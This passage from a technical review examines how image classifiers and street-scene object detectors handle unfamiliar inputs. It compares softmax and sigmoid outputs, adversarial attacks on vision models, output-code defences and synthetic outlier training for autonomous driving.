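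Mukhoti and colleagues address this more directly by measuring familiarity separately, but Li and colleagues argue that features have the same basic problem. They trained a network that told airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and a detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.54. The network had never needed to learn to tell dogs from cats. Mukhoti and colleagues' limit on stretching is meant to prevent such overlaps, but it preserves differences between inputs in general, and an image of a dog may differ from one of a cat no more than two images of cats differ from each other.

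Training with negatives changes the task the classifier learns. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class for "anything else" is the most natural fix, and sigmoid outputs with negatives have the same ideal scores. However, they doubt that the negative examples will be representative. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They name autonomous driving as a setting where each unknown object is different from the last, so no collection of negatives can be representative.

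Training on negative examples can also make a classifier worse at images it ought to recognise. In one test of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, detection improved on most collections of new classes, but accuracy on altered images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. This could be a bad trade-off for a vehicle, which should recognise a pedestrian in fog rather than abstain.

The other half of the objection is that a classifier can be highly confident about unfamiliar images. A classifier for cats and dogs can give an airplane a high score for "dog" if the airplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. In tests with ImageNet as the known images, pictures of striped textures produced the same range of confidence as ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, the usual output scores, including the highest logit, had an average FPR95 above 60%. A threshold high enough to exclude such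 images would also reject a large share of the known ones.

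## Unfamiliar images that score high, by accident or by attack

Some unfamiliar images score as high as familiar ones because they share features with a known class, and others because the network extrapolates badly to images like them. An attacker can also alter an image until one of its scores passes the threshold, or alter a picture of a pedestrian until every score is low.

### Features that known and unknown objects share

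A sigmoid output learns the features that separate its class from the other training images. If those other images show only cars and pedestrians, two thin wheels and a seated person are nearly enough to identify a cyclist. An image of a person in a wheelchair contains both, so it may also score high as a cyclist.

Suppose a network measures three features, each with a value of 1 when it is clearly present and 0 when it is absent, and calculates the cyclist logit as

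$$z = 3 \times \text{wheels} + 2 \times \text{seated person} + 2 \times \text{handlebars} - 4$$

With these invented weights, a cyclist has a logit of 3 and a score of 0.95. A mattress has a logit of −4 and a score of 0.02. A wheelchair user has a logit of 1 and a score of 0.73, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If the wheelchair is close to the camera and the wheel feature has a value of 2, the logit rises to 4 and the score to 0.98. Because a logit is a sum, a lot of one feature can make up for the absence of another. A threshold of 0.96 would reject the cyclist and accept this wheelchair user as a cyclist.

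Softmax might do better here. If the wheelchair user also has a logit of 1 for pedestrian and −4 for car, the softmax scores for cyclist and pedestrian are about 0.5 each, so a system with a threshold of 0.6 abstains. The sigmoid scores are 0.73 each, so a system that picks the highest-scoring class above its threshold names a class. Developers can correct this error by training on images of wheelchair users, though they would probably label the images as pedestrians or give them their own class instead of using them as negatives.

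The error is harder to correct when the network has learned no feature that separates the two objects, as with the network that placed dogs among its cats. If two images have the same features, any score calculated from those features will also be the same.

### Extrapolation in a ReLU network

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is a linear function of the pixels. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes how these switches divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one linear function in each.

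A straight line that leads away from the training images eventually enters a last region and stays there. From that point on, the logit of class k at distance α along the line is

$$z_k = m_k\,\alpha + c_k$$

where m_k is a constant slope and c_k a constant offset. If m_k is positive, the sigmoid score goes to 1 as α grows, and if m_k is negative, it goes to 0. Softmax instead gives a score of 1 to the class with the largest slope, whatever its sign. The table shows the limits for three invented sets of slopes.

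| Slopes for car, pedestrian, cyclist | Softmax scores | Sigmoid scores |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, −2, −3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, −3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Sigmoid outputs therefore have an advantage only in directions where every slope is negative. If each slope were negative with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, a network with three classes would give an all-low output in 73% of directions, but one with 100 classes would do so in only 0.003%. Real slopes are not independent, and since each output trains mostly on "no" examples, negative slopes may be more common than that. Nothing in the loss guarantees them. (A distance-based sigmoid is an exception, because its scores fall as the features move away from every class's centre.)

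*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the softmax half of this argument. It shows that ReLU networks almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. The theorem covers inputs made by multiplying every pixel of an image by the same large number.

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a photograph whose brightest pixel is 200 reaches the limit when its values are multiplied by 1.275. A camera may therefore never record an image far enough out for the last linear region to matter. But the limit only rules out scores arbitrarily close to 1, and a logit of 2.2 is enough for a score of 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues' sigmoid network often classified random noise as a digit without any magnification.

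Hein and colleagues also proposed a remedy for bounded inputs such as images. During training, a program starts with an input unlike the known images, searches for a similar input on which the network is most confident, and trains the network to be less confident there. The search is needed because there are too many possible images to cover with ordinary samples. In their tests, this method greatly reduced confidence far from the training data, while the error rate on known classes stayed about the same. A developer could do the same with sigmoid outputs by treating each input found this way as a negative example.

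### Why confidence often falls anyway

Softmax scores can help detect unfamiliar images, which they could not do if networks usually extrapolated badly. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report that softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on common tests, and that methods designed to improve on it typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute softmax's performance to two properties that networks acquire in training, even though the training is not designed to produce them.

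The first concerns the weights of the final layer. Each class's weights can be pictured as an arrow in the space of features, and the class's logit is high when an image's features point the same way. The softmax loss is lowest when the arrows are equally long and spread as evenly as possible, 120 degrees apart for three classes. Pearce and colleagues found roughly this arrangement in trained networks, although related classes such as dog breeds were closer together. An even spread leaves more room between the classes, where softmax confidence is low. To test whether this matters, Pearce's team fixed the arrows of a small network in various arrangements and trained the remaining layers on three handwritten digits. All the versions were about 99.5% accurate on digits, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained arrows were good at detecting pictures of clothes as unfamiliar.

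The second property is that a deep network filters out whatever doesn't help to separate its classes. An unfamiliar image contains few of the features that survive this filter, and seldom in the usual combinations. Its feature vector F therefore tends to be short and to point between the arrows. Under simplifying assumptions, which they accept for the sake of clarity, Pearce and colleagues estimate the top softmax score for K classes as

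$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\|F\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)}}$$

where θ is the angle between F and the nearest arrow. With three classes, a familiar image with a feature vector of length 6 that points straight along an arrow scores 0.9998. An unfamiliar one with length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.79.

To test the filter more exhaustively, the researchers trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black or white pixels and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all looked somewhat like digits. This supports the idea of a filter, but it also shows how shared features produce errors, since a few strokes in the right places are enough for high confidence even when no one has written a digit.

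Pearce and colleagues studied only softmax, and their explanation doesn't automatically apply to sigmoid outputs. As the feature vector shrinks to zero, each logit approaches the constant that the final layer adds for its class. If the constants are all equal, every softmax score approaches 1/K for K classes, whatever the constant is, but a sigmoid score approaches 0.5 if the constant is 0 and 0.02 if it is −4. The filter therefore leads to low sigmoid scores for every class only if the constants are clearly negative. There is some reason to expect negative constants, because without features, the best sigmoid output for a class is its share of the training images. For 100 equally common classes, that share is 0.01 and the constant is −4.6, but for three classes it is 0.33 and the constant is only −0.7. Training therefore does the least to lower scores on empty-looking images when a road-user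 classifier has few classes and no negative examples.

The researchers also estimated why detection fails. They trained networks on each of five datasets, used the other four as unfamiliar images, and compared the softmax scores with an estimate of how common each image's features were. The average AUROC was 0.884 for the softmax scores and 0.926 for the feature estimate. They attributed the difference of 0.042 to extrapolation and to ambiguous training images. They attributed the remaining 0.074, the gap between 0.926 and a perfect score of 1, to overlap, where known and unfamiliar images had the same features. The proportions varied by dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the known images, overlap lowered the AUROC by 0.175 and extrapolation by 0.020, but with pictures of clothes, overlap lowered it by 0.015 and extrapolation by 0.097.

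The figure for overlap includes every error in the density estimate, so a better estimate might have reduced it. If the figure is roughly right, changing the output function can address only the smaller part of the problem, because no output function can separate two images with the same features. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet helped more. Density then gave an almost perfect AUROC on all five datasets in a second group, but these were easy to tell apart because they consisted of satellite pictures, medical images, pets, flowers and bean leaves.

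The theorem from Hein and colleagues concerns magnified inputs, so it is compatible with the account from Pearce and colleagues, which concerns ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection. A vehicle's camera records ordinary pictures, so the second account is the better guide to accidental errors. An attacker is not limited to ordinary pictures and can look for the exceptions that score high.

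### What an attacker may want

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many numbers, 3,072 of them in a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1 and the network is roughly linear near a particular image, with weights averaging 0.05 in absolute value, then changing every pixel value by 0.03 (about 8 brightness levels out of 255) can shift a logit by 0.03 × 0.05 × 3,072, or 4.6. A mattress image whose logit for "car" was −4 would then have a logit of 0.6, and its score would rise from 0.02 to 0.65.

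Abstention offers some protection against an attacker who wants the system to accept an irrelevant image, since the attacker has to push at least one score over the threshold, but it doesn't protect against one who wants the system to miss a real object. The same shift of 4.6 in the other direction lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.08, and if the other scores are already low, the system abstains as designed.

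Sigmoid outputs may make a real object easier to hide. In a softmax classifier, any score the correct class loses goes to the other classes, and with three classes the top score can't fall below 0.33. In a sigmoid classifier, lowering the correct class's logit is enough to leave the object without a class. The harm depends on whether the vehicle treats such an object as an obstacle or as background.

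### Replacing softmax with sigmoids under a weak attack

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested whether classifiers are so confident about adversarial examples because their scores must sum to 1. They trained two small networks on handwritten digits in the same way, one with softmax and the other with sigmoids and binary cross-entropy. They then altered the test images at various strengths with a fast, one-step attack, which they chose because a stronger attack might have hidden the difference between the networks.

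The sigmoid network was less confident about the altered images, as hypothesized. Its accuracy also fell more slowly at first, but it dropped below the softmax network's once the change to each pixel exceeded about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues attribute both accuracy results to the link between softmax scores, which must sum to 1. Under a slight attack, any softmax score that the correct class loses goes to the other classes, so the first mistakes come sooner. Under a stronger attack, a wrong class's softmax score can rise only as much as the other scores fall, whereas its sigmoid score can rise without the others falling.

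The lower confidence is encouraging for abstention but inconclusive. It would help only if the altered digits scored far enough below the genuine ones for a threshold to separate them, which the experiment did not measure. Average confidence is also hard to compare between two different output functions, as in the test with random noise. And the experiment used a single pair of networks on a task where even simple classifiers do well.

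In another experiment on digits, the same researchers varied the number of classes from two to ten and found that classifiers with more classes were easier to fool. A camera that looks for only a few things might therefore be harder to fool, although the result comes from the same weak attack.

### Scores that are too high, and scores that look ordinary

An unusually high logit sometimes reveals an adversarial example. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways so that a network classified it as a radio. All three versions had a softmax score of 1, but their logits for radio were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No genuine photograph in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52 for any class, or above about 23 for radio.

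An attacker could also make an image with extreme logits look merely ambiguous. If two classes both have enormous logits, softmax divides the score between them, so the top score is a little above 0.5, as it might be for an ambiguous photograph. Sigmoid outputs would give both classes a score of 1, which is at least a warning sign when the classes exclude each other. But sigmoid scores, like softmax scores, don't show how large the logits are. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid score rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest using the logits as a first line of defence. A system could then abstain when the highest logit is implausibly large as well as when it is too small.

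An attacker who knows about an upper limit can stay below it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested thirteen published defences against attacks designed for each one.

According to the 2020 paper, most existing attacks produce images that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence or places abnormally close to the boundary between two classes. Both kinds are easy to detect, but an attack that aims for ordinary logits can produce images whose logits match those of an unaltered picture. This seems to be harder against networks trained on adversarial examples, and the paper does not establish how well a detector would work when added to such a network.

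Attacks can also fool detectors that check the features instead of the logits. One of the defences in the same paper rejected images whose class probabilities looked unusual for the class. An attack gave altered images almost the same internal features as genuine images of another class, and fooled both the classifier and the detector on CIFAR-10 in at least 99% of attempts. Once the features match, every statistic calculated from them matches too, so the feature distances and densities that help with accidental errors have the same weakness.

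### Output codes, a defence that used sigmoid-type outputs

*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) proposes a defence that gives each class a codeword, a string of bits, instead of its own output. The network has one sigmoid-type output per bit, and the system chooses the class whose codeword best matches the outputs.

A code is meant to identify the correct class even when some bits are wrong. With one output per class, the codewords for three classes are 100, 010 and 001, and any two differ in only two places. In the 16-bit code that Verma and Swami used for ten classes, any two codewords differ in eight places, so the correct one is still the closest when three bits are wrong. They also trained separate networks for different groups of bits, so that an image change that flipped one bit would be less likely to flip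 others.

If a is the list of outputs and C_k the codeword of class k, the score for the class is

$$p_k = \frac{\max(a \cdot C_k,\ 0)}{\sum_j \max(a \cdot C_j,\ 0)}$$

The product a · C_k is large when the outputs a agree with C_k, the codeword for class k. Dividing each product by their total makes the class scores sum to 1, so they can't all be low. With one sigmoid output per class, the mattress with logits of −2, −3 and −4 gets a final score of 0.65 for car, almost the same as with softmax. To allow "none of these" as an answer, a designer would have to look at the products before the division.

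Verma and Swami argue for sigmoids because their sigmoid-based score is uncertain over a much larger region of possible logits than softmax is. With two classes, softmax is uncertain only where the logits are nearly equal, while their score is also uncertain wherever both logits are clearly positive. Suppose an image has logits of 5 for car and −5 for pedestrian, and an attacker raises the pedestrian logit to 9. The softmax score for pedestrian becomes 0.98, but their score becomes only 0.50. To get a confident wrong answer, the attacker must also lower the car logit.

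A large region of uncertainty gives no protection, however, if the attacker can avoid it. The argument also relies on the assumption that moving the logits a given distance requires about the same amount of change to the image in both kinds of network. Verma and Swami observed this on several datasets but did not prove it.

The table gives some of their results. The attack columns show the share of altered images that each network still classified correctly. The noise columns show the share of random noise images with a top score below 0.9.

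| Network | Digits, attack | Digits, noise | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8.2% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 40.4% |
| One sigmoid per class | 9.3% | 68.4% | 6.0% | 49.2% |
| 16-bit code, one network | 42.1% | 67.3% | 9.9% | 70.0% |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | 92.9% | 98.8% | 51.5% | 99.9% |
| 32-bit code, separate networks | 89.8% | 100% | 57.4% | 98.9% |
| Softmax trained on adversarial examples | 92.5% | 35.1% | 47.0% | 98.1% |

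Replacing softmax with one sigmoid per class made the networks less confident about noise but hardly changed their resistance to attack. Nearly all the apparent protection came from combining longer codes with separate networks.

### How later tests weakened the claim

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives grounds to suspect that the attack had failed for a technical reason. The defence reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half of its range. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, on which a classifier with ten classes can be right only about 10% of the time. Verma and Swami had read the same accuracy curve as evidence of genuine robustness, because accuracy fell quickly as the changes grew.

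Such attacks use the slope of the network's output to find the most damaging pixel changes. The slope of a sigmoid score s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and 0.00005 at a logit of 10. The defence also took a logarithm after the sigmoid, which made the calculation numerically unstable. The attack therefore had almost no usable slope information, although damaging changes existed. An attack that bypassed the final sigmoid and the logarithm reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 20%, and repeated attempts reduced it to below 5%. Verma and Swami had reported 57%. Attacks on other sigmoid classifiers may also fail because the scores are saturated, so a failed attack doesn't show that the classifier is safe.

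In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020), Zhang, Tondi and colleagues tried to make networks return a particular wrong class, chosen at random, which is harder than simply causing an error. One task was recognising 32 kinds of traffic sign. An established attack succeeded on 81.5% of the signs with an ordinary softmax network but on only 42.3% with a 32-bit code, which suggested that the code offered protection. However, their own attack, designed for networks with separate outputs, succeeded on 93.3%, typically changing pixel values by about 3 levels out of 255. The same attack succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

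Zhang and colleagues also examined whether a system could use low confidence to abstain on the altered images. In the basic version of the attack on CIFAR-10, the wrong class had an average score of 0.546, well below the correct class's 0.908 before the attack, so a threshold would have caught many of the altered images. When they set the attack to produce higher confidence, the wrong class's average score rose to 0.993. The attack's success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%, and the changes to the pixels grew by less than half. A threshold high enough to exclude these images would also reject most genuine ones.

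The system could name a class only when every bit matches that class's codeword and abstain otherwise, an idea that the 2020 paper on adaptive attacks leaves as an exercise. If each of 16 bits were correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, this stricter rule would make the system abstain on about 15% of ordinary images. The rule probably wouldn't stop Zhang and colleagues' attack, which pushes every bit towards the codeword of the chosen class.

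*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) concludes that independent networks and well-separated codewords make output codes more robust to attacks designed to defeat them. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codes instead of fixing them in advance. Neither idea supports the original claim that changing the outputs is enough, because the independence comes from the networks that produce the outputs.

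All these attacks assume full knowledge of the network. A manufacturer can keep the weights secret, but an attacker with similar training images can build a substitute network. An attacker who can also query the real system can make the substitute resemble it more closely. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences against such attackers. Seven of the defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network.

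### Proven limits on the scores

Because so many defences fail against the next attack, some researchers look for limits they can prove. For an OOD detector, a useful guarantee would be that changing each pixel of a particular unfamiliar image by at most ε cannot make the image pass the threshold.

For a linear classifier, the proof is simple because a logit can rise by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. In the earlier example, a change of 0.03 per pixel value could raise the mattress's logit for car from −4 to 0.6, so there is no guarantee at a threshold of 0.5. With a limit of 0.01, the logit can rise only to about −2.5, which keeps the score below 0.08.

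For a deep network, a program can calculate the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, one layer at a time. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer because the calculation assumes that all the units reach their worst values together, even when no single image could cause this. The final limit may therefore be far above any score an attacker could achieve, and the program may fail to certify a safe image. Hein and colleagues' training method may instead underestimate the highest score, because it searches for the worst nearby image and can miss it. The method can therefore make a network more resistant but can't prove that it is.

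Sigmoid outputs suit this kind of proof because an upper limit on a class's logit gives an upper limit on its score, and that limit can be close to 0. With softmax, the program has to bound the differences between logits, and it can never prove that the top score is below 1/K.

The guarantees are narrow, however. Each one covers only small changes to one image, so a proof for 1,000 photographs of mattresses gives no guarantee for the next mattress. Verma and Swami complained in 2019 that certificates for known classes meant little beyond very small changes. One published method covered a total change of up to 0.5, which is half the change needed to turn a single pixel from black to white. A limit on pixel changes also doesn't cover a sticker or a different camera angle. And an upper limit on a mattress's scores doesn't prevent someone from hiding a pedestrian. For that, the developer would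 have to prove a separate lower limit on the pedestrian's score.

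## Object detection and segmentation in road scenes

The classifiers described so far take one image and return at most a few class names. Driving software has to find each road user in a street scene as well as classify it. An object detector does both and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. To produce the list, it scores thousands of regions, most of which contain only road, sky or buildings. Most regions therefore get low scores for every class, and the detector reports no object there, whereas the same output from a classifier suggests that the image is unusual.

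### How RetinaNet scores a street

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) describes RetinaNet, a detector with one sigmoid output per class.

1. The network turns the picture into several grids of features, with fine grids for small objects and coarse grids for large ones.
2. At each grid position, it considers nine boxes of fixed sizes and shapes, called anchors. Detectors of this type often score about 100,000 regions per picture.
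3. For each anchor, one part of the network calculates a sigmoid score for every class. Another part calculates four numbers that move and stretch the anchor to fit an object.
4. The program drops every anchor whose scores are all below the threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score.

During training, a program sets the targets for each anchor by comparing it with boxes that people have drawn around objects. It divides the area that the anchor shares with a drawn box by the total area that the two cover. If the result is at least 0.5, the target is 1 for that object's class and 0 for the others. If the result is below 0.4 for every drawn box, the anchor counts as background, a negative example with a target of 0 for every class. The program ignores anchors that fall in between. A single street photograph supplies tens of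 thousands of background anchors.

So many negatives can overwhelm the training. Each background anchor that the network already scores low adds little to the binary cross-entropy, but background can outnumber objects by 1,000 to 1. Lin and colleagues' focal loss gives less weight to anchors that the network already scores well. Let p be the score for the right answer, which is s if the anchor contains the class and 1 − s if it doesn't. The loss for one output is then

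$$FL = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p$$

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary binary cross-entropy, and Lin and colleagues found that a γ of 2 worked best. The table shows the total loss for the car output in a hypothetical image where every anchor has a car score of 0.1.

| Anchors | Binary cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 on background | 10,500 | 105 |
| 10 on cars | 23 | 19 |

The background contributes about 460 times as much loss as the cars with cross-entropy, and about 6 times as much with focal loss. Once the background scores fall to 0.01, their focal loss totals only 0.1.

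Lin and colleagues also changed the scores at which training starts. An untrained output normally has a logit near 0 and a score near 0.5, which gives 100,000 background anchors a total cross-entropy of about 69,000 per class. RetinaNet instead starts every class score near 0.01 by setting the final layer's bias to about −4.6, since log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6. This reduces the total to about 1,000, and it made training more stable with either loss. During training, only anchors on labelled objects push any score up.

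The score that minimizes focal loss differs from the probability of the class. With γ = 2 and no other weighting, the ideal score is about 0.31 if one in ten regions of a certain appearance contains a car, and 0.69 if nine in ten do. The ranking stays the same, but a developer who applied Chow's rule to these scores without correcting them would choose the wrong threshold.

Detectors can also reject background with a separate output. *Residual Objectness for Imbalance Reduction* (2019) tests a version of RetinaNet in which an "objectness" output learns to tell objects from background, while the class outputs train only on labelled objects. The detector therefore relies on the objectness score to reject a tree or a mattress. The paper reports competitive accuracy for this design. Ordinary RetinaNet without focal loss did clearly worse, with an average precision of 30.2 out of 100. Average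 precision is higher when a detector finds more objects, places boxes more accurately and reports fewer false detections.

YOLOv3, a fast detector from 2018, has an objectness output and scores each class independently. *YolOOD* (2024) notes that YOLOv3's basic design changed little through YOLOv5.

### When an unknown object counts as background

People who label street photographs draw boxes only around objects whose classes are on their list. If a training photograph contains a mattress and mattresses are not on the list, every anchor on it counts as background, with a target of 0 for every class. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues write in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) that detectors "explicitly learn not to detect unlabeled object classes". They cite Dhamija and colleagues' 2020 paper on open-set detection, *The Overlooked Elephant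 of Object Detection*, for the point that a detector assigns objects outside its classes to the background.

Unlabelled objects are common in driving data. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, used a pretrained detector to search 10,000 test images from BDD-100K, a large collection of driving scenes, and estimated that 16.5% contained at least one object outside the labelled classes. If the training images are similar, thousands of such objects serve as negatives. The detector has learned to give low scores to bins, trees, signs and much else, and it may well do the same for a kind of object that never appears in training, such as a mattress.

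If a classifier scores a mattress at 0.02 for every class, the system can respond to the low scores by slowing down or asking a person. A detector that gives the same scores to the anchors on the mattress omits it from the list of detected objects. The empty road beside it gets the same scores, so the rest of the vehicle's software receives no sign that anything is there. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because it also lets through background anchors. If one in 1,000 passed, the list would gain about 100 boxes on asphalt and walls in every picture.

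*YolOOD* treats the same property as a strength. It credits detectors with an inherent ability to distinguish objects of interest from irrelevant ones, and uses ideas from detection to recognise OOD images in multi-label classification. This suits deciding whether a photograph contains anything on a list, but on a road an unlisted object can still be an obstacle.

### How many unknown objects a detector misses

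Ilyas and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a detector on NuImages, a collection of street photographs with labels for cars, pedestrians, bicycles and other road users, and tested it on three sets of photographs of unusual objects. They ignored the class names in the output, so a sheep counted as found even if the detector labeled it a pedestrian.

They compared this detector with VOS, an earlier method that generates artificial features of unknown objects during training, and with their own method, SynOE-OD. All three used the same labelled photographs of known objects.

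| Test set | Unknown objects | Ordinary detector: found | Ordinary detector: false boxes | VOS: found | SynOE-OD: found | SynOE-OD: false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% | 144 | 2.9% | 85.2% | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% | 6,772 | 39.8% | 57.3% | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 28.7% | 3,932 | 17.3% | 64.6% | 2,565 |

The ordinary detector missed about three quarters of the objects in RoadObstacle and more than two thirds of those in LostAndFound. It did better on RoadAnomaly, but produced 15 false boxes for every object it found. VOS did worse than the ordinary detector on all three sets. It teaches a detector to score boxes it has already proposed, which doesn't help if the detector proposes no box on the obstacle.

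SynOE-OD adds synthetic unknown objects to the detector's training data. Ilyas and colleagues used ChatGPT to list 90 kinds of objects that would be unusual in a street. They then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to add these objects to street photographs, either on the open road or in place of a labelled road user. The training set had 82,197 labels for known objects and 15,604 for unknown ones. The researchers trained the detector with one extra class for all the unknown objects, so a penguin on the road has a target of 1 for "unknown", while asphalt has a target of 0 for every class. The detector can then distinguish an unknown object from no object, whereas low scores for all the known classes could mean either.

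The image generator sometimes painted another car where it should have painted a penguin, or left the road empty. The researchers therefore checked every painted region with Grounding DINO, which detects objects described in a text prompt. They restored the original image where a known object had reappeared and deleted the label where there was no object. Without the restoration step, the average precision for cars fell from 54.7 to 51.0, because the detector being trained learned to label some cars as unknown.

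The variety of objects in the training data seems to matter more than their overlap with the test objects. Of the 90 kinds of object in the training data, 20 also occur in the test sets. Removing those 20 from training reduced average precision by at most 1.5 points in a detector that works from images alone. In a version of Grounding DINO trained the same way, removing them reduced average precision on LostAndFound by 3.6 points, but removing 20 kinds that occur in none of the test sets reduced it by 4.1 points.

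The method makes the detector slightly worse on known objects. In one comparison, the average precision over all known classes fell from 40.8 to 38.8. The loss was 0.9 points for pedestrians, 3.5 for bicycles and 2.4 for motorcycles. Bicycles and motorcycles were rare in the training data, and the generator had sometimes painted over them. Using a quarter of the painted pictures reduced the average loss on known classes to 0.4 points, and detection of unknown objects was nearly as good as with the full set.

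### Unknown objects with familiar names

A detector can also locate an unknown object but label it as a known class. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) finds that unknown objects resembling the known classes are easier to locate than very different ones, but more likely to be mislabeled.

Wu and colleagues counted how many known objects detectors reported in images meant to contain none. They collected 1,000 near-OOD (out-of-distribution) images, with objects that resemble the known classes, and 1,000 far-OOD images, with very different objects or none. Every box that a detector reported therefore counted as an error. The table gives the number of boxes from three detectors trained on BDD-100K. Faster R-CNN first proposes likely regions and then classifies them, and RT-DETR is a newer design based on transformers.

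| Detector | Near-OOD pictures | Far-OOD pictures |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 701 | 666 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,576 | 1,634 |
| RT-DETR | 3,145 | 1,220 |

One picture can produce several boxes, so 701 boxes don't mean that 70% of the pictures caused an error. A detector that never reported anything would get a perfect score of 0, although it would miss every horse, cow and fallen branch. YOLOv10's lower numbers could therefore mean that it recognises more unknown objects as background, or only that it reports fewer boxes overall.

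Faster R-CNN is trained to score "background" alongside its object classes, but standard programs discard this score and label each box with the most probable object class. Wu and colleagues changed the program to drop a box when "background" has the highest score. On BDD-100K, this raised the share of reported boxes that were correct from 61% to 76%, but lowered the share of real objects found from 72% to 64%. Some of the dropped boxes contained distant or partly hidden cars.

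Filtering YOLOv10's boxes by their highest logit after detection hardly works. With PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, as the known images, this filter had an FPR95 of 92%, compared with 72% for the top softmax score and 54% for the distance to the nearest training features. One likely reason is that the detector has already used its class scores to decide which boxes to report. Unknown objects with low logits never reach the filter, and the rest have passed the same test as the known objects. The softmax score also reflects the gap between the classes, and the distance uses the features, both of which provide information that the first selection did not use.

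Wu and colleagues also found that errors in the usual tests make detectors look worse than they are. A long-used set of 1,852 pictures was meant to contain no known objects, but 104 of the pictures did. When a detector correctly reported a car in one of them, the test counted the detection as an error. Known objects made up about 13% of everything the detectors reported. Removing the faulty pictures lowered the FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points with PASCAL-VOC as the known images and by 5.6 with BDD-100K.

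Known images cause the opposite problem when they contain unlabelled objects. If a detector mistakes a camel in the background for a horse and a filter rejects the box, the usual procedure counts this as wrongly rejecting a known object. The engineer therefore loosens the threshold to keep 95% of the boxes, which lets more unknown objects through.

Unusual members of known classes also loosen the threshold. Wu and colleagues found that birds with rare shapes or colours often scored as less familiar than most unknown objects. Leaving out these birds reduced the FPR95 of the feature distance from 54% to 45%, and they recommend reporting results both with and without such examples. For a vehicle, the figure that includes them is the relevant one, because the vehicle must still recognise a pedestrian in a costume or under a large umbrella.

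### Two remedies with opposite aims

Wu and colleagues reduced the false labels by training their detectors further on about 2,000 pictures of objects that resemble known classes, treating every region of these pictures as background. On BDD-100K, YOLOv10's wrong boxes fell from 701 to 133 on near-OOD pictures and from 666 to 85 on far-OOD ones. Adding a filter based on feature distance reduced them to 80 and 47. Average precision on known objects fell by about one point on a scale of 100.

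The pictures used in this extra training came from a different collection than the test pictures, so the detector had done more than memorize particular images. Heat maps of the network's activity suggest what the training changed in a version trained on PASCAL-VOC. Before the extra training, the detector often reported birds in pictures of green trees, and the activity was on the leaves. Afterwards, the activity was more concentrated on the objects.

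A developer can also train a detector to avoid one known type of error. YOLOv10 falsely detected more than 1,000 pedestrians in a set of horse pictures. After training on 100 other horse pictures as background, it detected about 300. In a separate test, training on 64 pictures removed more than 60% of the errors, and training on 200 removed more than 80%.

Ilyas and colleagues train a detector to report an unknown object, while Wu and colleagues train it to leave the object out. The second approach could make a vehicle less safe if the vehicle has no other way to detect obstacles. The vehicle would probably slow down for a horse labelled as a pedestrian, but it would have no reason to slow down for a horse that the detector left out. Leaving the object out is safer if lidar or another system independently detects anything solid in the vehicle's path. It is also safer for images that contain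 no obstacle, such as trees that the detector mistakes for birds.

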